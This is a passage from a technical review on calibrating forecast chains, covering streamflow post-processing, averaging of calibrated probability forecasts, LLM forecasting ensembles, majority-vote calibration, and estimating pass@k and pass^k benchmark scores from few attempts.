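A river model trained on weather forecasts could learn their typical errors, which might make a separate input correction unnecessary. *Does Deep Learning Absorb Ensemble Forecast Post-Processing Benefits for Probabilistic Streamflow Prediction?* (Currier, 2026) describes an experiment to test this with 20 years of American reforecasts. It compares a conventional river model, run on both raw and corrected weather forecasts, with a neural network trained on many basins together. The network produces a separate distribution of flows for each member of the weather ensemble, which keeps weather uncertainty separate from river model uncertainty. The conference abstract reports no results.

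### Conditions that favoured each correction

The studies differ in ways that affect their results, especially in how much past data they used and what they counted as the true flow.

| Study | Data for fitting the output correction | Flow used as the truth | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hegdahl and colleagues, Norway | Previous 45 days | Simulated | Output correction, usually with temperature correction, up to 3 days ahead; input correction after that |
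| Sharma and colleagues, United States | 7 years | Measured | Both, with output correction alone often close |
| Benninga and colleagues, Poland | 2 years | Measured | Neither |
| Valdez and colleagues, Quebec | Not tested | Measured | Input correction, mainly in systems with one river model |

Output correction was most useful when the river model had persistent faults, such as a missing reservoir or badly chosen parameters, and the flow record was long enough to show them. Adding input correction helped when the rain forecasts had large biases. Neither worked in Poland, where the bias in the fitting years did not persist in the test years.

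Input correction clearly beat output correction only in Norway, where the comparison left out the river model's errors and the output correction had little data. With measured flow and a longer record, input correction's advantage might shrink or disappear. But some of its benefits should remain, because snowmelt would still have a threshold and weather errors would become more important several days ahead. How much input correction adds at those lead times depends on the rest of the chain. In Quebec, its effect on the CRPS fell with lead time in the two systems with a single river model and rose in the two that used seven.

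## Averaging probability forecasts: calibrate before or after

Many forecasts are averages of other forecasts. Ten people might each state the probability that a central bank will cut interest rates next month, or a language model might answer the question ten times, and the final forecast is the mean of the ten numbers. Statisticians call this pooling. It is a forecast chain whose second stage is arithmetic rather than a physical process that could add errors, but calibrated inputs still give a calibrated average only if they are all the same.

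### Why averaging makes calibrated forecasts too cautious

In 2010, Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting proved that a weighted average of calibrated probability forecasts is uncalibrated if the forecasts ever differ. The average also stays too close to the event's long-run frequency.

Suppose forecasters A and B are both calibrated, each says either 0.25 or 0.75, and all four combinations are equally common. These facts determine how often the event happens for each combination.

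| A | B | Average | How often the event happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0% |

When A says 0.75, the event must happen 75% of the time, so the frequencies in the top two rows must add up to 150%. Neither can exceed 100%, so the frequency in the row where A says 0.75 and B says 0.25 must be at least 50%. When B says 0.25, the event must happen 25% of the time, so the frequencies in the two rows where B says 0.25 must add up to 50%. Neither can be negative, so the frequency in that same row must also be at most 50%. It is therefore exactly 50%, which determines the frequencies in the other rows.

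When both forecasters say 0.75, the event is certain, because each has evidence that the other lacks. Their average is only 0.75, since an average never exceeds its largest input. Even so, averaging lowers the expected Brier score from 0.188 for either forecaster alone to 0.156. Correcting the average, so that 0.75 becomes 1 and 0.25 becomes 0, lowers it to 0.125.

The general proof is short. Let *Y* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, and let $p=wp_1+(1-w)p_2$ be the average of two calibrated forecasts. Calibration means that $\mathbb{E}[p_1Y]=\mathbb{E}[p_1^2]$, and likewise for $p_2$. It follows that

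$$\mathbb{E}[p\,(Y-p)]=w(1-w)\,\mathbb{E}[(p_1-p_2)^2]$$

The left side would be zero for a calibrated forecast. Here it is positive whenever the two forecasts differ, so events happen more often than stated when *p* is high and less often when *p* is low. The effect grows as the forecasters disagree more.

Averaging whole distributions has a similar effect. If one forecaster's wind distribution is centred on 8 metres per second and another's on 12, and each has a standard deviation of 2, their average has a standard deviation of 2.8. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, show that pooling tends to increase spread in this way. They say the extra spread helps explain why pooling works well when the individual forecasts are too narrow.

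### Correcting the average

Ranjan and Gneiting's remedy is the beta-transformed linear pool:

$$\tilde p=B_{\alpha,\beta}(w_1p_1+\dots+w_kp_k)$$

Here $B_{\alpha,\beta}$ is the distribution function of the beta distribution, which maps numbers between 0 and 1 to numbers in the same range. If the coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, the average doesn't change. Equal coefficients above 1 push it away from 0.5, so an average of 0.75 becomes 0.84 when both are 2, and 0.99 when both are 10. Unequal coefficients can also shift the forecasts up or down. The forecaster chooses the coefficients that best fit past events, so this is an output correction, much like EMOS applied to a power forecast.

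The forecaster could also repair the average in the example by changing the inputs. If every individual 0.75 becomes 1 and every 0.25 becomes 0, the averages become 1, 0.5 and 0, as they should be, but A and B are now badly overconfident. Someone correcting A and B separately would not make this change, because their original forecasts are already calibrated. Whether the forecaster fits the correction to the errors of the individual forecasts or to the errors of the average therefore matters more than whether the correction comes before or after averaging. Several studies that seem to disagree about the order differ mainly in which errors they fit the correction to.

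### Volunteers forecasting world events

The Aggregative Contingent Estimation System (ACES), a project funded by the US government, collected forecasts from volunteers on its website. Researchers used 176 of its questions, answered by 1,401 people, to compare calibrating forecasts before and after averaging them. Each question asked whether something would happen by a given date, such as whether Greece would default on its debt in July 2011.

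The correction worked on log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. This scale runs from minus infinity to plus infinity, with 0 for a probability of 0.5. The corrected probability *c* is given by

$$\log\frac{c}{1-c}=\gamma\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\tau$$

A γ above 1 sharpens the forecasts (moves them towards 0 or 1), and τ shifts them all up or down. The researchers fitted the coefficients on 90% of the questions, predicted the rest, and repeated this until they had predicted every question. The table gives the improvement over the plain average of the uncorrected probabilities, which had a Brier score of about 0.153.

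| Method | Brier score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities, then correct | 0.120 | 21.9% |
| Correct everyone in the same way, then average the probabilities | 0.123 | 19.7% |
| Correct everyone in the same way, then average the log-odds | 0.112 | 26.7% |
| Correct each person separately, then average the probabilities | 0.141 | 8% |
| Correct each person separately, then average the log-odds | 0.110 | 28.2% |

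The researchers recommended correcting everyone's forecasts in the same way and then averaging the log-odds. This method had almost the best average score and beat the plain average on 86% of the questions. It also beat separate corrections on 131 of the 176 questions, so separate corrections had a slightly better average score because of large gains on a few questions.

If every forecaster's log-odds are multiplied by the same γ and shifted by the same τ, the result is the same whether this correction comes before or after averaging the log-odds. The advantage of the method that corrects first over those that average probabilities must therefore come from averaging log-odds, which gives more weight to confident forecasts. If three people say 0.02, 0.02 and 0.5, their average probability is 0.18, but averaging their log-odds gives 0.07. The extra weight suited the ACES questions because most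 of the events did not happen.

The order of correcting and averaging does matter when forecasters average probabilities. Correcting the average improved the forecast by 21.9%, compared with 19.7% for correcting each person's forecast first. The difference means little, since the 95% confidence interval for the larger figure runs from 8.8% to 35.4%. In both methods the researchers fitted the coefficients to the combined forecast. When they instead fitted them to each person's own record and then averaged the probabilities, the improvement was only 8%, as one would expect from Ranjan and Gneiting's theorem.

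Some of the improvement came from removing a bias unrelated to averaging. The volunteers overestimated the chance that the status quo would change, so the correction lowered every average that was below about 0.68. Questions without a status quo and a deadline might need a different correction.

### Ensembles of image classifiers

Machine learning researchers had a similar debate about neural networks in 2020 and 2021. They often train several copies of a network from different random starting points and average the probabilities that the copies assign to each label. They correct the probabilities with temperature scaling, which divides the logarithms of the probabilities by one number, the temperature, and converts the results back to probabilities that sum to 1. A temperature above 1 lowers the network's confidence, and one below 1 raises it.

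*Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (Rahaman and Thiery, 2020) compares calibrating before and after averaging on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images with 100 possible labels. It measures expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence.

| Correction | Error of a single network | Error of the average |
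|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8% | 5.9% |
| Calibrate each network | 2.1% | 13.2% |
| Calibrate the average | – | 3.4% |

When Rahaman and Thiery calibrated each network before averaging, the error of the averaged forecast more than doubled. The uncalibrated networks were overconfident, and averaging partly offset this by making the forecast less confident. Once each network was calibrated, averaging made the forecast underconfident.

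Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, explain why averaging calibrated networks must produce an underconfident forecast if averaging makes them more accurate. A network's confidence is the probability it gives to its own top answer, and the averaged forecast can never be more confident than its members are on average. In Rahaman and Thiery's test, single networks were right 70.8% of the time, so calibrated networks should be about 71% confident on average. The averaged forecast was right 78.4% of the time but could be no more than about 71% confident.

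Wu and Gales also compared temperatures applied before and after averaging for four types of network. Correcting after averaging gave a lower calibration error in all four cases, but only one difference was larger than 0.3 percentage points (3.2% before, 2.2% after). One ensemble needed no correction because its error was already 1.6%.

In the opposing study, *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles*, Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues (2020) report that applying the temperature before averaging was slightly better in most cases. But they used a single temperature for all the networks, chosen to give the averaged forecast the best score, rather than calibrating each network individually. Rahaman and Thiery also tried this joint method, and it performed about as well as calibrating the average. The chosen temperature left the single networks slightly overconfident. Changing the inputs repaired the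 average in the same way in the example of A and B.

Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, revisited the question using ensembles of four or eight networks on image, text, table and graph data. They conclude that a joint temperature is preferable to individual ones, although the gains were often modest. For the image classifier, individual temperatures improved the calibration of the single networks but worsened that of the ensemble. The joint temperature improved calibration in three of the four tasks and could worsen it in the fourth, a graph classification task with only 4,110 examples. They also found that setting aside data to fit any correction leaves less for training, and that setting aside 1 to 5% usually worked best.

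### Language models as forecasters

A language model that answers the same forecasting question several times gives different probabilities, partly because it may find different news articles each time. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe a system that averages ten such runs and then sharpens the average. They tested it on questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI and human forecasts of real events.

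| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Mean of ten runs, with its log-odds multiplied by √3 | 0.1076 |
| Mean of the ten log-odds, multiplied by √3 | 0.1085 |
| Mean of ten runs, with a correction fitted to an older set of questions | 0.1104 |

Multiplying the log-odds by √3, or about 1.73, turns 0.6 into 0.67 and 0.85 into 0.95. Alur and colleagues took this number from earlier theoretical work to avoid fitting it to the benchmark. This sharpening improved the score more than averaging did. Sharpening before or after averaging the log-odds gives the same result, so the score of 0.1085 for that method is not evidence for either order.

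The scores also indicate how much the runs differ. If runs on the same question are independent, averaging ten of them lowers the Brier score by nine tenths of the variance between runs. The improvement of 0.0042 therefore implies a variance of about 0.0047, which means a run typically differs from the model's long-run average for that question by about 7 percentage points. Averaging an unlimited number of runs would lower the score by only about another 0.0005.

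The runs disagreed so little that averaging can have added only a little caution, so most of it was probably already present in each run. Alur and colleagues give the same explanation. They found that language models tend to give probabilities too close to 0.5, for example 0.6 when the right forecast is 0.85, and suspect that training on human feedback causes this. Because every run has the same tendency, a correction can remove it before or after averaging.

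Sharpening worsens the score on any question where the forecast was on the wrong side of 0.5. For example, moving a forecast from 0.6 to 0.67 worsens the Brier score if the event does not happen. The move improves the expected score only if such events happen more than 63.5% of the time, which is halfway between the two forecasts.

New evidence can improve a forecast in ways that reweighting probabilities cannot. When Alur and colleagues had another model read the ten forecasts and produce a final one, that forecast scored 0.1168, worse than the plain mean. When the model instead identified disagreements among the runs and searched for information to settle them, the score was 0.1125. Gneiting and Ranjan likewise describe combining the forecasters' information as the ideal, and combining their forecasts as the substitute when that is impossible.

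Averaging different models offers more variety than averaging repeated runs of one. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) sorted 70 language model forecasters into 16 overlapping groups, each of which had answered the same ForecastBench questions. They then tested 1,121 pairs to see whether two weaker models in a group could together match its strongest. They chose each pair's weights to minimize the combined forecast's past Brier score. The weights did not have to sum to 1, so the fit could correct the forecast's overall level while combining the two models.

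With fitted weights, 28% of the pairs matched or beat the strongest model, compared with 6% for a plain average. At least one pair did so in 11 of the 16 groups, but that figure is inflated because Peng and colleagues used the test results to pick the best pair in each group, from about 70 on average. In a control experiment, recalibrating single forecasters could not generally explain the pairs' advantage. This fits the example of A and B, where recalibration cannot improve either forecaster but combining them can.

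Peng and colleagues also tried fitted weights on log-odds. A different form of this method had worked very well for the ACES volunteers, but here only 7% of the pairs matched the strongest model. The better scale for averaging therefore seems to depend on the forecasters and the questions.

### Majority votes

People who label data for machine learning often answer the same question several times, and the share of votes for an answer can serve as its probability. A single vote has no stated probability, so calibration is possible only after counting the votes.

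The share of votes is usually too cautious. Suppose ten people answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, their errors are independent, and both answers were equally likely beforehand. If seven say yes and three say no, the odds in favour of yes are

$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{7-3}\approx 30\text{ to }1$$

The probability of yes is therefore about 97%, although the share of votes is only 70%.

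Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, examined 39 datasets labelled by people and found that majority votes were generally underconfident, with an average calibration error of 12.0%. They also proved that, in a very large crowd of independent voters, vote shares are calibrated only if the average voter is almost always right. If voters in such a crowd are right 70% of the time, the winning answer gets about 70% of the votes but is almost always correct.

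Singer and colleagues found that more elaborate methods had the opposite fault and were overconfident. One of these, the Dawid–Skene method, estimates each voter's reliability from the pattern of agreement, then calculates a probability much as in the example above. Such methods are probably overconfident because they treat voters' errors as independent, when some questions mislead many people at once.

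Temperature scaling lowered the average error of majority votes only from 12.0% to 10.6%. One problem is that a vote share does not show how many people voted. If each voter is right 70% of the time, a two-to-one vote makes the winning answer 70% likely to be correct, while a twenty-to-ten vote makes it more than 99.9% likely. Both have a share of two thirds, so recalibrating the share alone must treat them alike and cannot recover the lost information. Singer and colleagues reduced the error to 8.5% by averaging the vote shares with the Dawid–Skene probabilities before applying the temperature, so that the opposite faults of the two partly offset each other.

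They also compared human voters with language models on 800 pairs of texts, where the task was to decide whether one text follows from the other. Each pair had ten human votes, and eleven language models voted on the same pairs.

| Method | Calibration error, human votes | Calibration error, language model votes |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 16.9% | 1.5% |
| Dawid–Skene | 6.8% | 8.9% |

The language models probably had a low error of 1.5% because they often made the same mistakes. That would make agreement among them weaker evidence than agreement among people, and the plain vote share happened to be about right. If their errors had been independent, their vote shares would have been well calibrated only if the models were almost always right. The low error therefore does not mean that language models are better suited to voting. Shared mistakes would also explain why Dawid–Skene was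 more overconfident with models than with people. However, this is one dataset, and many of the models were small enough to run on a laptop.

### Why repeated samples from one model share errors

Runs of one language model share the same training and therefore the same gaps in knowledge. Random sampling varies the wording and some of the reasoning, but most runs will repeat any error in what the model learned or in how it interprets the question. Members of a weather ensemble similarly share their model's errors.

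Suppose again that A and B are both calibrated and that each forecasts 0.25 or 0.75 equally often, but let the share of cases in which they agree, *r*, vary. If the event happens half the time when they disagree, its probability when both forecast 0.75 is $0.5+0.25/r$.

| How often A and B agree | How often the event happens when both say 0.75 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 62.5% (independent evidence) | 90% |
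| 80% | 81% |
| 100% (identical forecasts) | 75% |

The average is 0.75 in every row, but the right correction ranges from leaving it unchanged to replacing it with complete certainty. A forecaster might learn to correct 0.75 to 0.9 when averaging forecasts from people with independent evidence. Applying the same correction to the average of two runs of one model would be overconfident.

Sharpening can then make the forecast worse than the plain average. Suppose a large crowd of people and a large number of samples from one model answer yes-or-no questions, and individual answers in both groups are right 76% of the time overall. Each person has a 76% chance of being right on every question, independently of the others. The model is right in 90% of its samples on four fifths of the questions and in only 20% on the rest.

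| | Independent people | Samples from one model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single answer | 76% | 76% |
| Accuracy of the majority | 100% | 80% |
| Average share of votes for the winning answer | 76% | 88% |
| Brier score of the vote share | 0.058 | 0.136 |
| Brier score after multiplying log-odds by √3 | 0.014 | 0.169 |

Sharpening greatly improves the people's vote share, which is underconfident. The model's vote share is already overconfident, because on a fifth of the questions 80% of its samples give the same wrong answer. Drawing more samples would not correct this, and sharpening raises the wrong answer's probability from 0.8 to 0.92.

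Sharpening helped the AIA Forecaster even though its ten runs came from one system, because the main error they shared was excessive caution. Whether another model's main error is also excessive caution can be learned only from its record on questions with known answers. Using several models does not guarantee independent forecasts. Aitchison and others (2026), cited by Peng and colleagues, found that forecasts from the most advanced models can be highly correlated, and that weaker models with more varied forecasts can add more to an ensemble. A sharpening factor fitted to one mix of models may therefore be too large or too small for another, even if every model in both is calibrated.

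## From repeated model attempts to a benchmark score

When several people forecast the same event, each gives a probability, but a language model solving a mathematics problem gives only an answer. A grader marks the answer as a success or a failure, and the mark can change from one attempt to the next. The model's success rate on a problem is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. Testers cannot observe this probability, so they estimate it with the observed success rate, which is 0.4 if the model succeeds in 2 of 5 attempts.

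A benchmark score is the output of a short forecast chain. The success rates are the input, and the rule that combines them into a score is the conversion model. As with pooling, this second stage is only arithmetic, but if the rule is nonlinear, noise in the success rates can bias the score.

### Three combining rules

Let $p_i$ be the model's success rate on problem *i* of a benchmark with *M* problems. The mean score is the average success rate. The score called pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed, each averaged over the problems. If attempts at a problem are independent, the three scores are

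$$\text{mean}=\frac1M\sum_i p_i,\qquad \text{pass@}k=\frac1M\sum_i\bigl[1-(1-p_i)^k\bigr],\qquad \text{pass}^k=\frac1M\sum_i p_i^{\,k}$$

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used pass@k to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. They print three of their 164 problems, on which Codex had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The combining rules give very different scores for these three problems:

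| Success rate | At least one success in 10 attempts | Ten successes in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Average: 0.36 | pass@10: 0.63 | pass^10: 0.12 |

Each problem's score has to be converted to pass@10 before the scores are averaged. Putting the mean score of 0.36 into the pass@10 formula would give 0.99 instead of 0.63, because that would treat all three problems as moderately hard.

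The right rule depends on how people will use the model. Pass@k suits tasks where something, such as tests for a computer program, can pick out a correct answer. A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of the problems in one attempt and 77.5% at least once in 100 attempts. When Chen and colleagues didn't run the tests and instead chose, for each problem, the program to which the model gave the highest average probability, only 44.5% of the chosen programs were correct. Pass^k suits tasks where every failure matters, such as a step that a company runs automatically thousands of times a day.

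The rule also affects how varied the attempts should be. Testers can raise a setting called the sampling temperature to make a model's answers more random. For one version of Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for pass@100.

### Estimating the scores from a few attempts

The mean score needs no correction for sampling. If a model makes *n* attempts at a problem and *c* succeed, the expected value of the observed success rate *c*/*n* is exactly the true success rate *p*. The average over all problems is therefore also unbiased, even with a single attempt per problem. More attempts reduce the noise in the mean score without changing its expected value.

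For pass@k, testers could simply make *k* attempts at each problem and count the problems with at least one success. This is also unbiased but very noisy. Chen and colleagues instead made 200 attempts per problem and estimated pass@k, for *k* up to 100, with

$$\text{pass@}k\approx\frac1M\sum_i\left[1-\binom{n-c_i}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

The fraction is the share of all sets of *k* attempts that contain no success. If one of five attempts succeeded, there are ten ways to choose two attempts, and six of them miss the success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.4. The estimator is unbiased because the attempts in any set all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, and averaging over the sets does not change that expected value. For pass^k, the matching estimator is the share of sets in which every attempt succeeded, $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$.

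Both estimators need at least *k* attempts per problem, since a set of ten can't be drawn from five attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) adds that the attempts must be independent and that *n* should be fairly large compared with *k*. It criticizes counting one program's test cases as separate attempts; a program that passes 9 of 10 test cases is one failed attempt.

With exactly *k* attempts, the pass@*k* estimate for each problem is either 0 or 1. If the success rate is 0.1, the estimate of pass@10 from ten attempts has a standard deviation of 0.48 per problem, compared with 0.09 for the observed success rate. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) derives the full distribution of the estimator for any number of attempts.

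### Observed success rates vary too much

When testers have fewer than *k* attempts, they may be tempted to insert the observed success rates into the pass@k formula. Chen and colleagues warn that this is biased. The cause is that observed success rates differ more from problem to problem than the true ones do:

$$\operatorname{Var}\!\left(\frac{c}{n}\right)=\operatorname{Var}(p)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{n}$$

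The first term is the real variation in difficulty. The second is binomial noise, which comes from making only *n* attempts. Suppose every problem has a success rate of 0.1 and gets five attempts. The true rates do not vary, but the observed rates have a variance of 0.09/5 = 0.018, or a standard deviation of 0.13.

Observed success rates are therefore overdispersed, so a correction has to remove variance. EMOS usually adds variance before the conversion, since raw weather ensembles are usually underdispersed. The comparison is inexact, because an ensemble's spread is between forecasts for one occasion, while the spread in success rates is between problems.

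For *k* = 2, the bias equals the noise exactly. The expected value of $(1-c/n)^2$ is $(1-p)^2$ plus the variance of *c*/*n*, so the estimate of pass@2 in this example is 0.018 too low on average. The bias gets much larger when *k* exceeds the number of attempts. With a success rate of 0.1, the true pass@10 is $1-0.9^{10}=0.65$. This is what happens when a tester estimates it from five attempts per problem:

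| Successes in 5 attempts | Share of problems | Observed rate | Estimate of pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 32.8% | 0.2 | 0.893 |
| 2 | 7.3% | 0.4 | 0.994 |
| 3 or more | 0.9% | 0.6 or more | about 1 |

The average estimate is 0.37. Most of the shortfall comes from the 59% of problems with no success, since the formula treats them as impossible. Problems with at least one success get estimates that are too high, but not by enough to make up the difference, because an estimate cannot exceed 1. For pass^k, the estimate is biased upward. If every problem has a success rate of 0.9, the true pass^10 is 0.35, but the estimate from five attempts averages 0.63.

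Consider a second benchmark, where the model always solves 37% of the problems and never solves the rest. Each problem's observed rate is exactly right, because all five attempts succeed or all five fail. With these rates, the formula gives the correct pass@10 of 0.37.

The two benchmarks give the same estimate, but one needs raising to 0.65 and the other needs no change, so no correction that uses only the final number can be right for both. Testers could learn a typical adjustment from other models they have tested with many attempts, but it would work only if the new model's success rates had a similar distribution. Information is lost in the same way when a wind farm's power forecasts reach full capacity on two different days.

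The number of successes on each problem does distinguish the benchmarks. About 40% of problems on the first have between one and four successes, and none on the second do. The correction therefore has to use the results for individual problems, before the formula combines them.

### Correcting the success rates

One correction adds an imaginary success and an imaginary failure to each problem's record, so a problem with no successes in five attempts gets an estimated success rate of 1/7, or about 0.14. This is the Bayesian estimate for someone who initially considers every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, recommend a version of this correction for ranking models and prove that it always ranks them in the same order as the mean score.

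They ranked 11 models on four mathematics competitions and counted how many attempts per problem each method needed before its ranking settled on the one from 80 attempts. Their estimate needed about 44 attempts on one competition and 27 on another, while pass@k needed about 70 and 49. On the other two competitions, pass@k often never settled on that ranking. However, the 80-attempt ranking was based on the mean score, and pass@k can rank models differently for good reason. A model that always solves the same 37% of problems and never solves the rest has a higher mean score than one with a success rate of 0.1 on every problem, but a lower pass@10.

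Adding the imaginary attempts also builds in too strong an assumption about difficulty. If every true success rate is 0.1, adding them to five real attempts raises the average estimate to 0.21. A better correction uses the benchmark results to estimate how the success rates are distributed.

The beta-binomial method assumes that the success rates follow a beta distribution, which covers numbers between 0 and 1 and can take many shapes. Its two parameters, α and β, determine the shape, and its mean is α/(α + β). If both parameters are large, the success rates cluster around the mean. If both are close to zero, nearly all the success rates are close to 0 or 1.

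For any α and β, the probability of seeing *c* successes in *n* attempts at a randomly chosen problem is

$$\Pr(c)=\binom{n}{c}\frac{B(\alpha+c,\;\beta+n-c)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

where *B* is the beta function, a standard function that computers can evaluate quickly. The tester multiplies these probabilities over all the problems and has a computer find the α and β that make the product largest. The formula already includes binomial noise, so the fitted distribution describes only the variation that noise cannot explain.

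The last step averages the pass@k formula over the fitted distribution, which gives

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\prod_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{\beta+i}{\alpha+\beta+i}$$

Suppose the fit gives α = 0.5 and β = 4.5. The mean success rate is 0.1, but most problems are harder than that and a few are much easier. The formula gives a pass@10 of 0.45. About 68% of problems would have no success in five attempts, and inserting their observed success rate of zero into the formula would give them no chance of success in ten. The fitted distribution gives such a problem a 31% chance of at least one success in ten new attempts.

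As with a wind forecast, the tester has to convert the whole distribution rather than its centre. In this example, the problems with no success in five attempts have an average success rate of 0.05. Putting 0.05 into the formula would give 40% instead of 31%, because the formula is curved.

The method can also distinguish the two example benchmarks. With enough problems, the fit for the first gives very large values of α and β in a ratio of 1 to 9, so pass@10 is close to 0.65. The fit for the second gives values of α and β close to zero in a ratio of 37 to 63, so pass@10 is close to 0.37.

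A single beta distribution cannot describe every benchmark. If a benchmark has one cluster of problems with success probabilities around 0.2 and another around 0.8, it needs two. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, therefore fit a weighted mixture of up to four beta distributions. They choose the number with the Bayesian information criterion, adding a distribution only if it improves the fit enough to justify its three extra parameters. A single fit gives both pass@k and pass^k for every *k*.

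Every such method must make an assumption about the shape of the distribution. With one attempt per problem, a benchmark where every success rate is 0.1 cannot be distinguished from one where the model always solves 10% of the problems and never solves the rest, yet pass@10 is 0.65 on the first and 0.10 on the second. We can estimate only the averages of $p$, $p^2$ and so on up to $p^n$ from *n* attempts per problem, while pass@k depends on the averages up to that of $p^k$. When *k* is greater than *n*, the averages of the powers above $p^n$ have to come from the assumed shape.

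### Tests against larger numbers of attempts

Unlike many claims about AI systems, an estimate of pass@60 from five attempts is easy to check, because testers can make more attempts. Tironi and colleagues used existing records of 80 attempts per problem, divided into 104 groups that each covered one model on one benchmark. Eighty groups came from one set of mathematics competitions, 20 from another, and four from a science set of 3,600 graduate-level questions in 72 fields. They estimated each score from a few randomly chosen attempts and compared the result with the unbiased estimate from all 80.

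The table gives the average error in percentage points with five attempts per problem and *k* = 60.

| Test set | Problems per benchmark | pass@60, observed rates inserted | pass@60, beta mixture | pass^60, observed rates inserted | pass^60, beta mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mathematics set | 30 | 12.29 | 4.57 | 16.96 | 5.77 |
| Second mathematics set | 30–53 | 8.82 | 3.77 | 23.35 | 9.94 |
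| Science set | 3,600 | 17.93 | 1.59 | 14.49 | 1.78 |

Their main measure averages the error in pass^60 with the error in the mean of pass@1 through pass@60. The mixture reduced this combined error from 13.65 to 1.42 points on the science set and from 12.90 to 4.84 points on the first mathematics set. In at least 95% of the groups in every set, the mixture did better than inserting the observed rates.

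The gain was probably larger on the science set because that set has 3,600 questions. Thirty problems are too few to show much about the shape of a distribution, however well the method removes the noise from each one. The models and the difficulty also differed between the sets, so the number of questions may not be the only reason. The extra flexibility of a mixture did not cause the larger gain, because every fit to five attempts on the science set used a single beta distribution. So did 95% of all the fits in the study, so the results mostly test the simple beta-binomial method.

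The correction also reduced the number of attempts needed. The median group needed 15 attempts per problem with the mixture to bring the error on the main measure down to 3 points, compared with 35 with the observed rates.

Once the number of attempts reached *k*, the unbiased estimator was better. Its average error for pass@k on the first mathematics set was 0.88 points, compared with 1.72 for the mixture. This comparison somewhat favours the unbiased estimator, because the reference scores came from the same estimator and included the same attempts. Tironi and colleagues still recommend it whenever there are at least *k* attempts. Testers have then in effect observed the chain's output, so they do not need an assumption about the distribution of success rates.

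Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, tried to predict much further ahead. They had records of 10,000 attempts per problem on mathematics and programming benchmarks, and used a small fraction of those attempts to predict pass@k for *k* up to 1,000. Their beta-binomial method gave the most accurate predictions across the models and benchmarks they tested.

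The usual earlier method fits a straight line to the logarithm of pass@k against the logarithm of *k*, then extends it. With little data, the line often rose above 100%. Kazdan and colleagues note that the points are not independent, because they all come from the same attempts, and are not equally precise. The relationship may also be straight only for large *k*, or not at all.

Another method sorts the observed success rates into bins and fits a beta distribution to them. It consistently underestimated pass@k for large *k*. Kazdan and colleagues attribute this to the binning, but the method also treats binomial noise as real variation between problems, which the beta-binomial method avoids.

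They also changed how testers distribute attempts across problems. For large *k*, pass@k depends almost entirely on the hardest problems, since a model that solves a problem on 25% of attempts is nearly certain to solve it at least once in 100. Their procedure gives each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the one with the fewest attempts.

This makes the observed success rates misleading even for estimating the mean score. If testers stopped at the first success, a problem with a true success rate of 0.1 would have an observed rate of 0.26 on average. The beta-binomial fit still works, because the rule for choosing the next problem depends only on results that the fit already includes.

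In a simulation with 64 problems and only 256 attempts in total, the beta-binomial method's typical error for pass@1000 was 0.4 percentage points when every problem got the same number of attempts and 0.2 with the new procedure. The method that used bins was typically off by 17 points with equal numbers of attempts. But the simulated success rates were evenly spread between 0 and 1, a special case of the beta distribution, so the simulation suited the beta-binomial method perfectly. On real benchmarks, Kazdan and colleagues found it hard to isolate the benefit of the new procedure.

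Real success rates may not follow a beta distribution, and more attempts at the same problems would not remove the resulting error. A fitted beta distribution implies that the model will solve every problem if *k* is large enough. If half the problems are impossible for the model, pass@k cannot exceed 50%, but a few failed attempts cannot show whether a problem is impossible or just very hard. In a simulation of this case, Kazdan and colleagues found that giving every problem the same number of attempts led to overestimates, and that concentrating attempts on the hard problems greatly reduced the error.

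### When every attempt has to succeed

How attempts are combined into a score can matter more than any statistical correction. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Every model attempted each question six times.

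Kelly and colleagues calculated pass@4 and pass^4 for single questions and then for whole families. Family pass^4, the strictest test, requires a model to succeed in all four attempts at each of the four questions, 16 in total. Family pass@4 requires only one success in the 16. Six attempts per question were enough to estimate both with the unbiased estimators.

| Model | Single attempt | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass@4 | Family pass^4 |
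|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 100.0% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 100.0% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
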